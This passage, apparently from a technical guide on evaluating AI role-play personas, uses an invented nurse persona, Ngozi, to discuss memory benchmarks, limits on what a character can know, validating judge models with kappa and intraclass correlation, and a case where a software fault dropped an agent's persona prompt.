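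A summary can also keep the facts but lose what they mean to the persona. If a user often mentions working weekends, a neutral summary records that he works weekends, while Ngozi might conclude that he is avoiding his father. *From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that a character can answer only by interpreting scattered facts from its own point of view. Searching the entries saved by the memory system Mem0 gave a recall of 0.74 for the facts needed to answer, but only 0.36 for the interpretations. The researchers' own system, which stores both facts and interpretations, reached 0.77 and 0.73, although they had trained it on the same kind of data.

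**Retrieving saved entries** means that the app stores the conversation history as separate entries and, for each new message, fetches those that look most relevant, usually by comparing embeddings. This typically fails when the important entry doesn't resemble the message. For example, "I'm dreading this week" has little in common with "Mum's having her hip done on Thursday", so the search may instead return an old complaint about a busy week at work. *EvalMem* (2026) traced wrong answers to the stage that caused them, which was most often retrieval.

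A tester can find out where Ngozi's memory fails by putting the missing entry into a copy of the conversation. If she then answers correctly, the model can use the information and the app failed to store or fetch it. If she still gets it wrong, a better search won't fix the problem.

### From 2024 to near-perfect scores

Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped how researchers test memory for facts. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of them, LoCoMo. Each simulated speaker had a persona and a timeline of life events. Pairs of speakers talked over as many as 35 sessions, and people corrected the resulting conversations, which average 300 turns and 9,000 tokens. Some test questions need one fact, while others combine several facts, depend on dates or are meant to trick the model. At the time, even the better systems were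 56% behind people overall and 73% behind on questions about time.

LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues, has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. The user reveals each fact in passing, for example by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. The questions cover five abilities: finding a detail, combining sessions, reasoning about time, noticing that a fact has changed, and admitting that the user never mentioned something. If Ngozi's user says at turn 25 that the operation has moved to Friday, a later question about the day tests whether the model noticed the change.

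Scores on LongMemEval and LoCoMo are now high. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval and describes both as nearly saturated. Using a 27-billion-parameter model that runs locally, *MemStrata* (2026) reaches 92.6% on LongMemEval, graded only against the reference answers, and 90.91% on LoCoMo.

These figures depend heavily on the setup, including which model writes the answers. Mem0 scored 84.0% on LongMemEval in *MemDerive* (2026), but no more than 59.4% in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), which used different answering models with reasoning switched off. One system's score in one paper can't be compared with another system's score in a different paper.

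LoCoMo also has a faulty answer key. The blog post *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) lists 99 wrong answers among 1,540 questions, which would limit a perfect system to about 93.6%. One of these questions asks for a car model that the speakers never name. Experts who checked a sample for *LazyMem* (2026) found a similar rate, 19 errors in 314 questions. The problem with LongMemEval is that its shorter version fits inside the context window of most current models, as penfieldlabs points out, so a model can read everything and doesn't need to store anything.

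The differences reappear on harder questions. In MemDerive, a system has to work out the answer from records that keep changing. Four memory systems got between 30% and 48% right, a plain keyword search got 58%, and a model with the full history got 80%, or 93% when it was allowed to reason. On LongMemEval, by contrast, Mem0 had beaten the keyword search.

Both older benchmarks have a more basic gap for a persona. They mostly test recall of what somebody said (the second row of the table), and always through direct questions about the fact. Ngozi could score 95% and still tell users how to clear a cache. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recall of the user's state was close to chance in ANCHOR, a benchmark for companions.

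### Using a memory without being asked

Users seldom quiz a companion about what they have told it. The user whose mother is going into hospital on Thursday is more likely to write "I'm dreading this week", and expect Ngozi to know why, than to ask her which day it is. Ngozi uses the memory if she replies "Thursday will pass. Who's going with you?", but not if she replies "Weeks pass. Make some tea", even if she would have said "Thursday" when asked for the day.

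Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Remember*, test memory with MemReal-Bench, released in November 2026. They had a model write new conversations based on patterns from a month of real conversations between users and characters. The new conversations total 4,617 turns; some are between two speakers and others are in groups. The benchmark has 511 direct questions about these conversations and 310 situations in which a good reply depends on something from the past that the latest message doesn't mention.

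A reply can pass without mentioning the past. If a user once asked a character to keep some distance, a reply that keeps that distance passes. Repeating the user's words or offering general sympathy fails.

| What the model received | Direct questions correct | Situations handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Entries from Mem0 | 71.0% | 29.0% |
| Entries from A-Mem | 73.4% | 34.8% |
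| Entries and guidance from MindMem | 82.6% | 59.0% |
| The correct memories | 96.7% | 50.7% |

In the last row, the model was given the right memories and could answer almost any question about them, but used them in only half of the situations. The direct questions match only 176 of the situations, so the two columns don't cover quite the same memories. On those 176, the model succeeded 55.7% of the time, still 41 points below its score on the direct questions.

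Jia and colleagues' MindMem did better in the situations than supplying the correct memories alone. It keeps notes on the user, the character and their relationship. Before each reply, a small model reads these notes to work out what the user might need, so the reply draws on an interpretation as well as a list of facts. Even so, in 64 of the 100 failures that Jia and colleagues examined, the necessary memory was in the context. They sampled these failures by category, so the share among all failures may differ.

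Judging whether a reply has used a memory is also harder than judging whether an answer is right. The judge model agreed with the human majority on 93.3% of direct answers but 80% of situations. That error rate can't explain a 41-point gap, but it could easily account for a difference of a few points between systems.

*MemUse* (2026) found the same split with a different method. Replacing a summary with more and more of the original conversation raised accuracy on existing recall benchmarks from 19.7% to 70.1%. But the share of replies that naturally showed memory of a topic stayed between 22% and 25%, and users' satisfaction didn't change.

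Correcting a companion's failure to use the past could make it bring up old conversations too often. MemReal-Bench would not penalize this, because every situation in it needs something from the past. Behnam and colleagues studied 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion. In a random sample, only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on anything outside the current thread. When they did, the relevant message was a median of 2,157 messages back. Models also brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often when the same earlier text was labeled "memories", even where nothing from the past was needed.

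So a test of Ngozi should mix messages that call for a memory with others that don't. If a user asks for a soup recipe and she replies by asking about his mother's hip, she has remembered correctly but answered poorly.

### Memories that explain a decision

A persona's past should also affect what the character does. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMROLE*, built a dataset for this from 75 novels, with 2,000 character profiles and 14,844 scenes. They chose scenes in which a character makes a real decision, and removed anything in the scene description that gave the decision away. Each character has a pool of memories, written from that character's point of view and drawn only from earlier scenes in which the character was present.

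They then trained two models to reason in three steps before replying: understand the situation, choose the relevant memories, and plan the response. A judge model scored 20-turn conversations from novels the two models hadn't seen in training.

| Model | Use of memory | Fidelity to the character | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 64.5 |
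| MemRole 32B | 73.0 | 56.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, before training | 45.9 | 43.6 | 49.1 |

Training raised MemRole to Claude's level on memory use, but MemRole still scored 13 points lower on fidelity to the character. A model can therefore choose and use the right memories and still portray its character less convincingly.

An experiment with the smaller MemRole model supports the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues removed the step that chooses memories, the memory score fell by 10.1 points and the dialogue score by 3.1. Removing the planning step lowered them by 2.5 and 5.2 points respectively. Both scores fell each time, so they aren't independent, but each step affected one score more than the other.

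The rule that a character's memory pool includes only events the character was present for leaves out much of what a real person would know, since people also learn from letters, gossip and the news. The rule prevents leaks from later chapters, but it would also make Ngozi forget anything her sons had told her about their own lives.

### Answering what the character can't know

A model may break a character's limits because it doesn't notice them, or because it notices them and answers anyway. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to distinguish these two causes. It has 40 real and fictional characters, eight each from the English-speaking world, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Two native reviewers per region checked the questions.

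The test covers each limit twice, in separate conversations. In the first, the model playing Shakespeare should answer no when asked whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy from *The Queen's Gambit*. In the second, it answers a multiple-choice question about who taught her to play chess. The correct choice among the five options is always "I cannot answer that question". Other questions concern modern things, such as what Shakespeare does when his smartphone battery dies.

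GPT-4o recognised the limit 91.3% of the time but declined to answer only 18.9% of the factual questions. All six models more often recognised the limit and answered anyway than failed to recognise it.

The next table covers the 732 questions about people from outside the character's world. The third column is calculated from the percentages Han and colleagues report.

| Model | Said the character didn't know the person | Of these, answered anyway | Of these, gave the right fact |
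|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 643 | 643 | 519 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 669 | 407 | 388 |
| GPT-4o | 588 | 571 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 446 | 446 | 243 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 390 | 390 | 234 |
| Qwen3 8B | 353 | 220 | 101 |

GPT-5.5 answered every time, usually correctly, and gave the right fact five times as often as the much smaller Qwen3 8B. This fits the idea that a stronger model has more knowledge to withhold. But Gemini, which could also have answered most of the questions correctly, declined in 262 cases, so having the knowledge doesn't make the failure inevitable. Stronger models did better on questions about modern objects. GPT-5.5 recognised the limit but answered anyway in 4.5% of those questions, compared with 41.0% for Llama and 65.0% for GPT-4o.

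Only about one in ten of GPT-4o's answers was right, while random choice among the four remaining options would have given one in four, so its result needs a different explanation. It may have been acting out ignorance by guessing wrong. The benchmark still counts that as a failure, even though no knowledge has leaked.

The prompt's wording may have made the problem worse, because it includes instructions both to "select the correct answer" and to answer as the character would. The benchmark also can't detect a model that declines every question, since declining is always correct.

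#### Regional differences

Averaged over the six models, the rate of answering despite recognising the limit was highest for Spanish characters (56.0%), followed by English-speaking (48.6%), Chinese (45.7%), Indonesian (37.9%) and Korean ones (36.5%). These averages come from the paper's breakdown by model, and the figures in its main text are 2 to 3 percentage points higher, in the same order.

Han and colleagues suggest that models have learned more about well-documented Western characters and so have more difficulty holding that information back. The results for individual models don't consistently support this. GPT-5.5's rate was lowest with the English-speaking characters (38.9%) and higher with the Korean ones (50.4%), and Qwen3 8B also did worse with Korean characters than with English-speaking ones. With only four historical characters per region, one unusual character could shift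 the result. The four English-speaking characters include the film boxer Rocky Balboa, whom the benchmark treats as a figure from before 1900. None of the regions is African, so we can't use these figures to predict what to expect from Ngozi.

#### Asking both questions in one conversation

Han and colleagues also had GPT-4o answer both questions in the same conversation. Once it had answered that, for example, Shakespeare didn't know Beth Harmon, it declined 80.6% of the factual questions about people outside the character's world, up from 10.4%. They don't claim that GPT-4o stayed within the character's knowledge any better, since it may just have been keeping its answers consistent.

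The tester should therefore ask Ngozi whether she knows anything about computers in one copy of the conversation, and about the cache in another.

### Limiting what the memory can return

Stored memory can also break a character's limits. Suppose an app runs Ngozi and several other characters with a shared memory, and a user has told a different character about his divorce. A similarity search may retrieve that entry for Ngozi, who has never heard about it.

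Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying in Character*, present ReverieMem, a memory system that restricts the search to what each character could know. It turns a novel into three kinds of memory:

- summaries of each scene in the first person, for the characters who were there;
- separate facts, each tagged with the characters who could know it, because they took part, saw it happen, belong to a group that shares the information, or live in a world where everyone knows it;
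- patterns of speech and behaviour for different situations.

When someone asks a character a question, the system first finds relevant scenes from that character's past, then searches the facts tagged for that character for missing details. If the scenes and facts don't support an answer, the model is prompted to say so in the character's voice. For instance, Inspector Lestrade shouldn't confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made while Lestrade was out of the room.

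Tang and colleagues tested it with 4,386 multiple-choice questions on eight novels. The character could know the answer to 2,442 of them and should have declined the other 1,944. Their overall score is a weighted harmonic mean,

score = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/a₁ + n₂/a₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answerable and out-of-bounds questions, and a₁ and a₂ are the shares handled correctly. A system that does badly on either kind gets a low score, so declining everything doesn't pay.

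| System (all with GPT-5 mini) | Answerable questions | Out-of-bounds questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9 |
| BookWorld, the best rival | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3 |
| ReverieMem without the limits on facts | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6 |
| ReverieMem without the separate facts | 10.8% | 93.1% | 17.8 |

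Ordinary retrieval improved recall but made the characters much worse at declining to answer. Adding this kind of memory to a persona can therefore raise its score on the second test in this section and lower its score on the third. The last row shows the opposite problem, a character that stays within the limits by claiming to know almost nothing.

The comparison with other systems gives ReverieMem an advantage, because judgements about which characters could know a fact determine both what it may retrieve and which answers count as correct, and the other systems didn't have this information. Tang and colleagues checked these judgements themselves, without independent annotators. Comparing ReverieMem with and without the limits on retrieval is fairer, since both versions store the same facts. In that comparison, the limits added 20.7 points.

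Stories written with ReverieMem also won an average of 78.9% of direct comparisons with BookWorld's across five models and two generation methods. But when DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote without a script, the judge preferred ReverieMem's characters for fidelity in only 30.4% of comparisons with a simple character profile.

A filter on saved entries would keep the divorce from Ngozi, but it can't remove what the model learned in training, so she might still explain how to clear a cache. A tester should check for both kinds of leak and ask questions she ought to answer, such as how to tell when labour has started. If the user explains at turn 20 what a cache is, she should be able to repeat the explanation at turn 40, but she still shouldn't know what a cookie is.

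## Checking the judge model

A program can check whether Ngozi said "Thursday", but it can't tell whether her joke was dry or whether her advice put family first. Most of the studies so far used a judge model for such questions. If the judge is equally strict throughout, comparing early replies with late ones still works. If it becomes more lenient as conversations get longer, its scores can hide real drift, and there is no way to tell from the scores alone.

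### What a judge sees and what it gets wrong

A judge prompt usually contains the reply, something to check it against, a scoring guide and instructions on how to answer. In *Persistent Personas?*, the judge answered one question at a time, such as how well a reply fitted the character's background. The prompt described each score from 1 to 5, and the judge had to give its reasoning before the score. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter prompt. The judge must quote three to five passages as evidence, ignore vivid wording and length, and look for reasons an answer might not deserve a high score.

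Even with a careful prompt, a judge can share the tested model's biases. The three judges in *Stable Personas* were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were also among the models tested. If all three share a bias about how people with ADHD talk, they will reproduce it in dialogue and then rate that dialogue highly. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues warn that agreement among judges may reflect shared biases.

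Judges also tend to reward obvious markers, as Zhu's judge did with the "nya" in the earthquake message. If Ngozi opened with an Igbo proverb and then gave the default assistant's advice, a judge might score her highly for cultural framing.

Too little context causes a different error. For example, the judge model that received Ethan Thompson's lines one at a time did not flag a false one.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and intraclass correlation

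The usual way to check a judge model is to have people score some of the same replies. Suppose a person and a judge model rate the same 100 of Ngozi's replies. Each calls 90 of them consistent, and they give the same rating to 86.

| | Judge: consistent | Judge: inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Person: consistent | 83 | 7 |
| Person: inconsistent | 7 | 3 |

The judge agreed with the person on 86% of the replies, but it found only three of the ten that the person considered inconsistent. A judge that called every reply consistent would have agreed with the person 90% of the time.

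Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement we would expect by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the chance agreement. If both raters call 90% of replies consistent but choose them at random, they will both say "consistent" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "inconsistent" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22. If each rater had called 50% of replies consistent, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same observed agreement of 86% would give a κ of 0.72. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to more than two raters.

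Kappa in this form treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as no better than one between 1 and 5. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the conversations. The version in *Stable Personas* can be written as

ICC = V_c / (V_c + V_j + V_e)

where V_c is the variance between conversations, V_j is the variance caused by some judges giving higher scores than others overall, and V_e is the remaining disagreement. If these are 16, 2 and 2, the ICC is 0.80. If the conversations become more alike and V_c drops to 6, the ICC drops to 0.60, even though the judges disagree exactly as much as before.

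### How well published judges matched people

*Persistent Personas?* reports an overall κ of 0.65 between its judge, the small open model Selene Mini, and one of the researchers, who rated 250 items. The breakdown is less reassuring:

| What they rated | Exact agreement | Within one point | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refused a request | 98% | – | 0.96 |
| Answers to questions about the character | 72% | – | 0.44 |
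| Answers to general requests | 58% | – | 0.12 |
| Persona scores in the dialogues | 64% | 94% | Not reported |
| Personality scores | 62% | 88% | Not reported |

The judge was excellent at spotting refusals, but that is weak evidence that it can tell whether a reply fits a persona such as Lestat. For general requests, it had to pick the better of two answers, and the researchers attribute the low κ to pairs that were equally good. The persona scores have no κ, and agreement within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, since a judge that always answered 4 would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5. The overall figure of 0.65 therefore isn't good evidence that the persona scores are accurate.

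Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues report the closest agreement between judge models and experts. Five psychologists rated 20 first-person accounts of a working day without knowing which persona had produced them. The ICC was 0.92 among the psychologists, 0.87 among the three judge models, and 0.95 between the two groups' average ratings. The sample covered strong, moderate and weak symptoms, and the resulting wide spread of scores makes a high ICC easier to reach. The psychologists also didn't rate any of the 18-turn conversations in which the personas appeared to fade.

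In those conversations, the ICC among the judges fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.75 at turn 12 and 0.69 at turn 18. Part of this fall may have occurred because the conversations became more alike as the stronger personas faded. A rough calculation from the published group averages suggests that this alone would have lowered the ICC to between 0.75 and 0.78. The judges probably also disagreed more, though the confidence intervals are wide (0.51 to 0.92 at turn 6 and 0.32 to 0.84 at turn 18). The study averaged the three judges' scores, which is more reliable than using one judge. An ICC of 0.69 for a single judge implies about 0.87 for the average of three.

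Abdulhai and colleagues found that people often disagreed about consistency. Thirty annotators rated dialogue extracts on a six-point scale, and the researchers reduced the ratings to "consistent" or "inconsistent". According to the paper's tables, pairs of annotators agreed 72.9% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.303. The judge, Llama 70B, agreed with people 80.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.552.

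The running text gives different averages: 69.2% and 0.063 among people, and 76.7% and 0.400 between the judge and people. The tables also list an agreement of 49.6% and a kappa of 0.504 for the Q&A measure in open conversation. Kappa can't be higher than the raw agreement it is based on, so either one of these numbers is wrong or they come from different comparisons.

The judge scores higher than the annotators in both sets of averages, and Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that it is more reliable. Another possible explanation is that the paper describes the judge's aim as matching human consensus. A consensus is less noisy than any one person's ratings, so a judge can agree with it more often than two people agree with each other. The weak agreement among people also limits what any judge's ratings can show, because if two careful readers can't agree on whether a patient's line fits the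 persona, there may be no correct answer.

### Five judges score the same replies

Ding and colleagues tested how much their results on coding sessions depended on the judge. They gave their main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the question and the reply. They didn't tell it whether the reply followed a real session or filler text, or how far into the session the question came. They then had judges from five model families score Claude Sonnet 5's replies across all 57 sessions.

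The average drift ranged from +0.166 with the Sonnet judge to −0.116 with the GPT judge, on a scale from 0 to 3. By the GPT judge's scores, real coding work made the replies slightly more like the default assistant's. The average over all five judges was +0.037, about 1% of the scale. For the Sonnet and GPT judges together, it was +0.025, indistinguishable from zero.

The judges must have scored some feature differently, and that feature must have been more common in one set of replies than in the other. A difference in strictness can't explain their different drift measurements, because taking half a point off every reply would leave the drift unchanged.

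Every judge did find more drift in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Judges can agree on which models drifted more even when they disagree about whether a particular model drifted at all. For example, one judge might measure a drift of 0.60 for one model and 0.05 for another, while a second judge measures 0.35 and −0.20. Both judges find a difference of 0.55 between the models.

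#### Small samples can mislead two judges at once

In a separate check, Ding and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 as judges on 190 replies from 19 models. The two gave the same score 61.1% of the time and were within one point 93.7% of the time, with a κ of 0.42. Average drift was 0.32 with either judge. For Haiku 4.5, however, drift was +0.80 with Sonnet as judge and −0.20 with GPT-5.

That comparison used only five replies after the real session and five after filler. When the researchers repeated it with 125 of each, the two judges measured +0.90 and +0.82. The reversal happened partly because the sample was small and partly because GPT-5 had sometimes used up its token limit on reasoning, which cut off its answer.

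DeepSeek V3 is a more worrying case because the judges agreed, which shows that a second judge does not protect against bad or insufficient data. Both measured −1.00 in the small sample, but +0.44 and +0.54 with 125 replies per condition. Some of the original replies were empty, and the repeat used a different provider.

#### What a tester can report

After an audit like this, a tester can report which models drifted more if every judge ranks them in the same order. The tester can also safely report counts that need no judge. Ding and colleagues counted six features of each reply, including phrases like "as an AI", expressions of preference, paragraph breaks and length. The main pattern in these counts broadly matched the judge's scores, although it accounted for only 35% of the variation between replies.

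The absolute size of the drift may depend on the judge, so it isn't safe to report as a fact about the model. "Ngozi lost 0.17 points" describes one judge's scores, and another judge's scores might show a gain. A better report would be "Both judges found that model A lost more of Ngozi's style than model B did, and the share of model A's sentences under 15 words fell from 90% to 60%."

Retention also depends on the judge, so the tester should calculate it separately for each one. Dividing by the initial difference cancels out a judge's general strictness, but not a bias that affects Ngozi's late replies more than the baseline's.

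### Replies that are almost right

A judge model may catch obvious failures but miss the slight ones that make up gradual drift. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested judges on both, starting with replies written to express a high or low level of one Big Five trait. In the easy set, the mismatched cases paired a reply with the opposite profile, such as an imaginative reply with a profile low in openness.

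In the hard set's wrong cases, the profile and the reply reflected different traits. For example, a friend congratulates the speaker on finishing a book. The correct reply for a very agreeable speaker thanks the friend for being so selfless and kind. A wrong reply, written for a very extraverted speaker, also thanks the friend but proposes a night out with dinner and drinks. Other wrong cases kept the reply and changed the trait in the profile.

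An evaluator passed the strict test only if it scored the correct case above every wrong one in its group, so a tie counted as a failure. The pairwise measure compared the correct case with one wrong case at a time and gave half a point for a tie.

| Evaluator | Easy set, strict | Hard set, strict | Hard set, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.0% | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 44.6% | 78.9% |
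| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9% | 40.9% | 77.0% |
| Selene Mini | 74.4% | 23.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5, ordinary prompt | 77.8% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 with PRISM | 97.6% | 68.2% | 80.9% |

GPT-5.4 did almost as well as people on the easy set but far worse on the hard one. Selene Mini, the judge from *Persistent Personas?*, did worse on both. That study used famous characters rather than single traits, so these results don't apply to it directly, but they are a reason to be cautious about small changes in its persona scores.

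PRISM is Li and colleagues' own method. It asks about three aspects of a reply separately: what it is trying to do, how it treats the other person, and its language. For each aspect d, the model chooses between a description that fits the persona (A), an unclear one and one that doesn't fit. PRISM then reads off the probability the model gives to A and averages the three:

score = (1/3) · Σ q_d(A)

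These probabilities rarely tie, whereas whole-number scores from 1 to 5 often do, which explains much of PRISM's advantage on the strict test. On the pairwise measure, PRISM was only two points ahead of GPT-5.4. The method also needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

PRISM is less reliable at showing what went wrong. In 63.3% of hard cases, the aspect that a Llama-based version scored lowest was one that human annotators had also marked as wrong.

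The hard set has a weakness too, because an agreeable person might well invite a friend to dinner. Still, people rated the correct cases 4.21 out of 5 on average and the wrong ones 2.24, so they could see most of the differences.

A tester can write similar cases for Ngozi. The reply "Ring the hospital's social worker. Then ring your cousins" has her short sentences and her concern for family, but it puts professionals before relatives. A judge that passes this reply isn't reliable enough to score her values.

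### Comparing a persona with itself

Zhang and colleagues wanted to evaluate personas for which nobody has a correct description, such as a simulated user built from one short chat. They compare what the persona reports about itself with what it does. The model fills in an 18-item questionnaire on six personality traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, five times in different orders. It then makes choices in 30 everyday scenarios, where every option has a fixed score, and writes 18 free answers for a judge model to rate.

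Each method produces six trait scores. Consistency is the Pearson correlation between the self-report scores x and the behaviour scores y:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The scenario choices need no judge, so a result that holds for both kinds of behaviour is unlikely to be the judge's doing. Replacing the judge for the free answers changed the results by only 0.019 on average.

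To validate the method, the researchers used 75 well-known people and fictional characters whose personalities an online community had rated. They described each one to the models in five ways, from a list of traits to raw dialogue. The five types of description ranked in the same order by self-consistency as by agreement with the community's ratings.

The link was weaker for individual personas. Personas that matched their own self-reports better also tended to match the community's ratings better, but the correlation was only 0.29 to 0.44. The method was least accurate when the model had only dialogue to go on, which is the situation it was designed for. In that case, the model's self-reports had a correlation of about 0.30 with the community's ratings.

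Like line-to-line consistency, it also can't tell whether the model is playing the right person.

Pearson's r also cannot detect fading, because it does not measure the strength of a trait. Suppose a persona rates itself 5, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1 on the six traits, while its behaviour scores 4, 3.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2. Every trait is half as far from the midpoint in behaviour as in the self-ratings, but r is still 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report Lin's concordance coefficient, which penalises such differences and would be 0.8 here.

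Ngozi has a written description, so her tester doesn't need this method to find out what she should be like. The scenarios are still useful because their choices have fixed scores, so the tester can test her values without a judge.

### A procedure for checking the judge

1. **Collect a human sample.** Take replies from early and late turns, with and without the persona, and add some almost-right replies like the one about the social worker. At least two people should rate each reply, and people who know Enugu should rate cultural framing. For each property, report the full table of agreements and disagreements as well as kappa or the ICC, because a judge that works for memory may not work for style.
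2. **Use judges from two model families.** Where possible, neither should come from the family of the model playing Ngozi. Report their scores separately before averaging them, and collect more replies if they disagree about the direction of a change.
3. **Hide the conditions.** The judge shouldn't know the turn number, the model's name or whether the reply came from the baseline. Memory questions need some context, but the full history would reveal the turn, so give the judge only the relevant earlier message, such as the one that mentions Thursday.
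4. **Add a measure without a judge for each property where possible.** For style, count words per sentence. For values, use forced choices with fixed scores. For memory, check the answer against the recorded fact. Cultural framing is the hardest, but people from Enugu can write multiple-choice questions about customs that Ngozi still keeps.

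## Reading the four results together

Averaging the four test results for the Ngozi persona into one score for comparing models can hide differences between the individual results, as the invented figures below show. Each figure is a retention score at turn 40, which is the share of Ngozi's initial difference from the no-persona baseline that remains. The memory column covers only questions about her own history.

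| Model | Style | Values | Cultural framing | Memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Model A's Ngozi still writes short, dry sentences and still says that she has two sons and began her training in 1984. But she often tells the nurse to do whatever feels right, and she remembers turkey and crackers at Christmas. A user who trusts Ngozi's judgement would get much of the default assistant's advice in Ngozi's voice, and might not notice because her style and the facts about her life are still right.

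Model B's Ngozi is weaker on all four tests. Her sentences are a little longer, she is less firm about family, and she sometimes gets a detail about Enugu or her sons wrong. Users might find her watered down, but every part of the character is still present.

With model C, users would notice the change within a few messages, because Ngozi now sounds like an assistant and keeps getting her past wrong. Her advice has hardly changed, but they might still feel that she is gone, as some users did after the updates Boles describes.

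An average lets a good result on one property make up for a bad result on another, which rarely makes sense for a persona. Getting 1984 right doesn't make up for telling the nurse to leave her father. A tester can instead set a minimum for each property before the test. With a minimum of 0.60 for every property, only model B passes. The minimums can also differ. For example, a companion that gives advice might need a higher minimum for values than for style.

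The average for a single property can also hide a fault. Behnam and colleagues tried a simple search limited to the most recent messages in real companion conversations. It found the message it needed 95.9% of the time overall, but only 2.2% when that message was far back. Few replies depended on distant messages, so these failures hardly affected the average. Ngozi's memory score would look just as good if most of the questions were about the last few turns.

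### A companion audit with two separate scores

In *Best Friends, Not Forever*, Narayanan Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) tested AI companions over long periods and scored persona separately from memory. Their audit, ANCHOR, tests for "persona collapse", the loss of a companion's role, boundaries, values or style, and for "behavioural drift", in which these wear away gradually or repeatedly. It covers 2,008 synthetic conversations with 27 personas, four models, nine interaction schedules and three memory settings.

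The researchers tested the persona with a sealed 102-item questionnaire and judgements of individual turns, and tested memory with 110 questions about what happened in the conversations. The models answered an average of 44.4% of the memory questions correctly. Their recall of the user's state was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. No model reliably kept its persona or remembered the conversation in any configuration, and no memory setting consistently solved the problem.

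According to the questionnaire, some models kept more of the persona than others, and some parts of the persona lasted better than others. The questionnaire results also depended on the choice of evaluator and disagreed with the turn-level judgements, much as self-reports and behaviour diverged in the ADHD study. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues conclude that an audit should not combine these results into one score for trust or stability.

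These results are a good reason to report persona and memory separately, but they don't show that the two fail for separate reasons. A single problem could have caused both poor scores. To find out, we would need to know whether the personas collapsed in the conversations where recall was worst.

### When the history stays and the character goes

In February 2026, a user sent an ordinary greeting on the chat platform Discord to Paul, an always-on personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent answered that it couldn't send messages there and referred to Paul as someone else. The user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and on the next turn the agent spoke as Paul again.

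Before the greeting, the software had sent the agent a series of automated "heartbeat" messages, which are scheduled prompts to check for anything that needs doing. Fraile Navarro investigated the obvious explanation, that this repetition had made the agent lose its persona. In 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident, the agent never failed.

The real cause was a software fault. The software added the persona to the system prompt when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. In one recorded session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the 21-message history stayed intact.

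The main experiment compared sessions that received the persona prompt on every turn with sessions that received it only on the first. Each session went through 1 to 15 heartbeats before the user's greeting. The agent failed if it sent the user an automated acknowledgement, didn't recognise that the user was on Discord, or treated Paul as someone else.

| Persona prompt | Heartbeats | Sessions with any failure | Sessions that treated Paul as someone else |
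|---|---|---|---|
| First turn only | 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| First turn only | 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| First turn only | 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| First turn only | 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Every turn | 1 to 15 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In total, 37 of the 40 sessions without a continuing prompt failed, and none of the 20 with one did. A single heartbeat was enough for a session to fail, and adding more didn't make failure more likely.

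Losing the prompt didn't always make the agent lose the persona. When a conversation with a person, full of references to Paul's character, replaced the heartbeats, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else on the next turn. The conversation seems to have kept the persona going for a while. In five sessions where the agent spoke of Paul as someone else while the prompt was missing, restoring the prompt made it speak of Paul as itself again.

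#### Represented and enacted identity

The user's correction in the original incident seemed to bring Paul back. In the experiment, the same correction restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 affected sessions, and even those agents hadn't fully recovered. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?", only one answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the prompt. The other recovered agents identified themselves as Claude, the underlying assistant, although some added that "Paul" was the bot's name.

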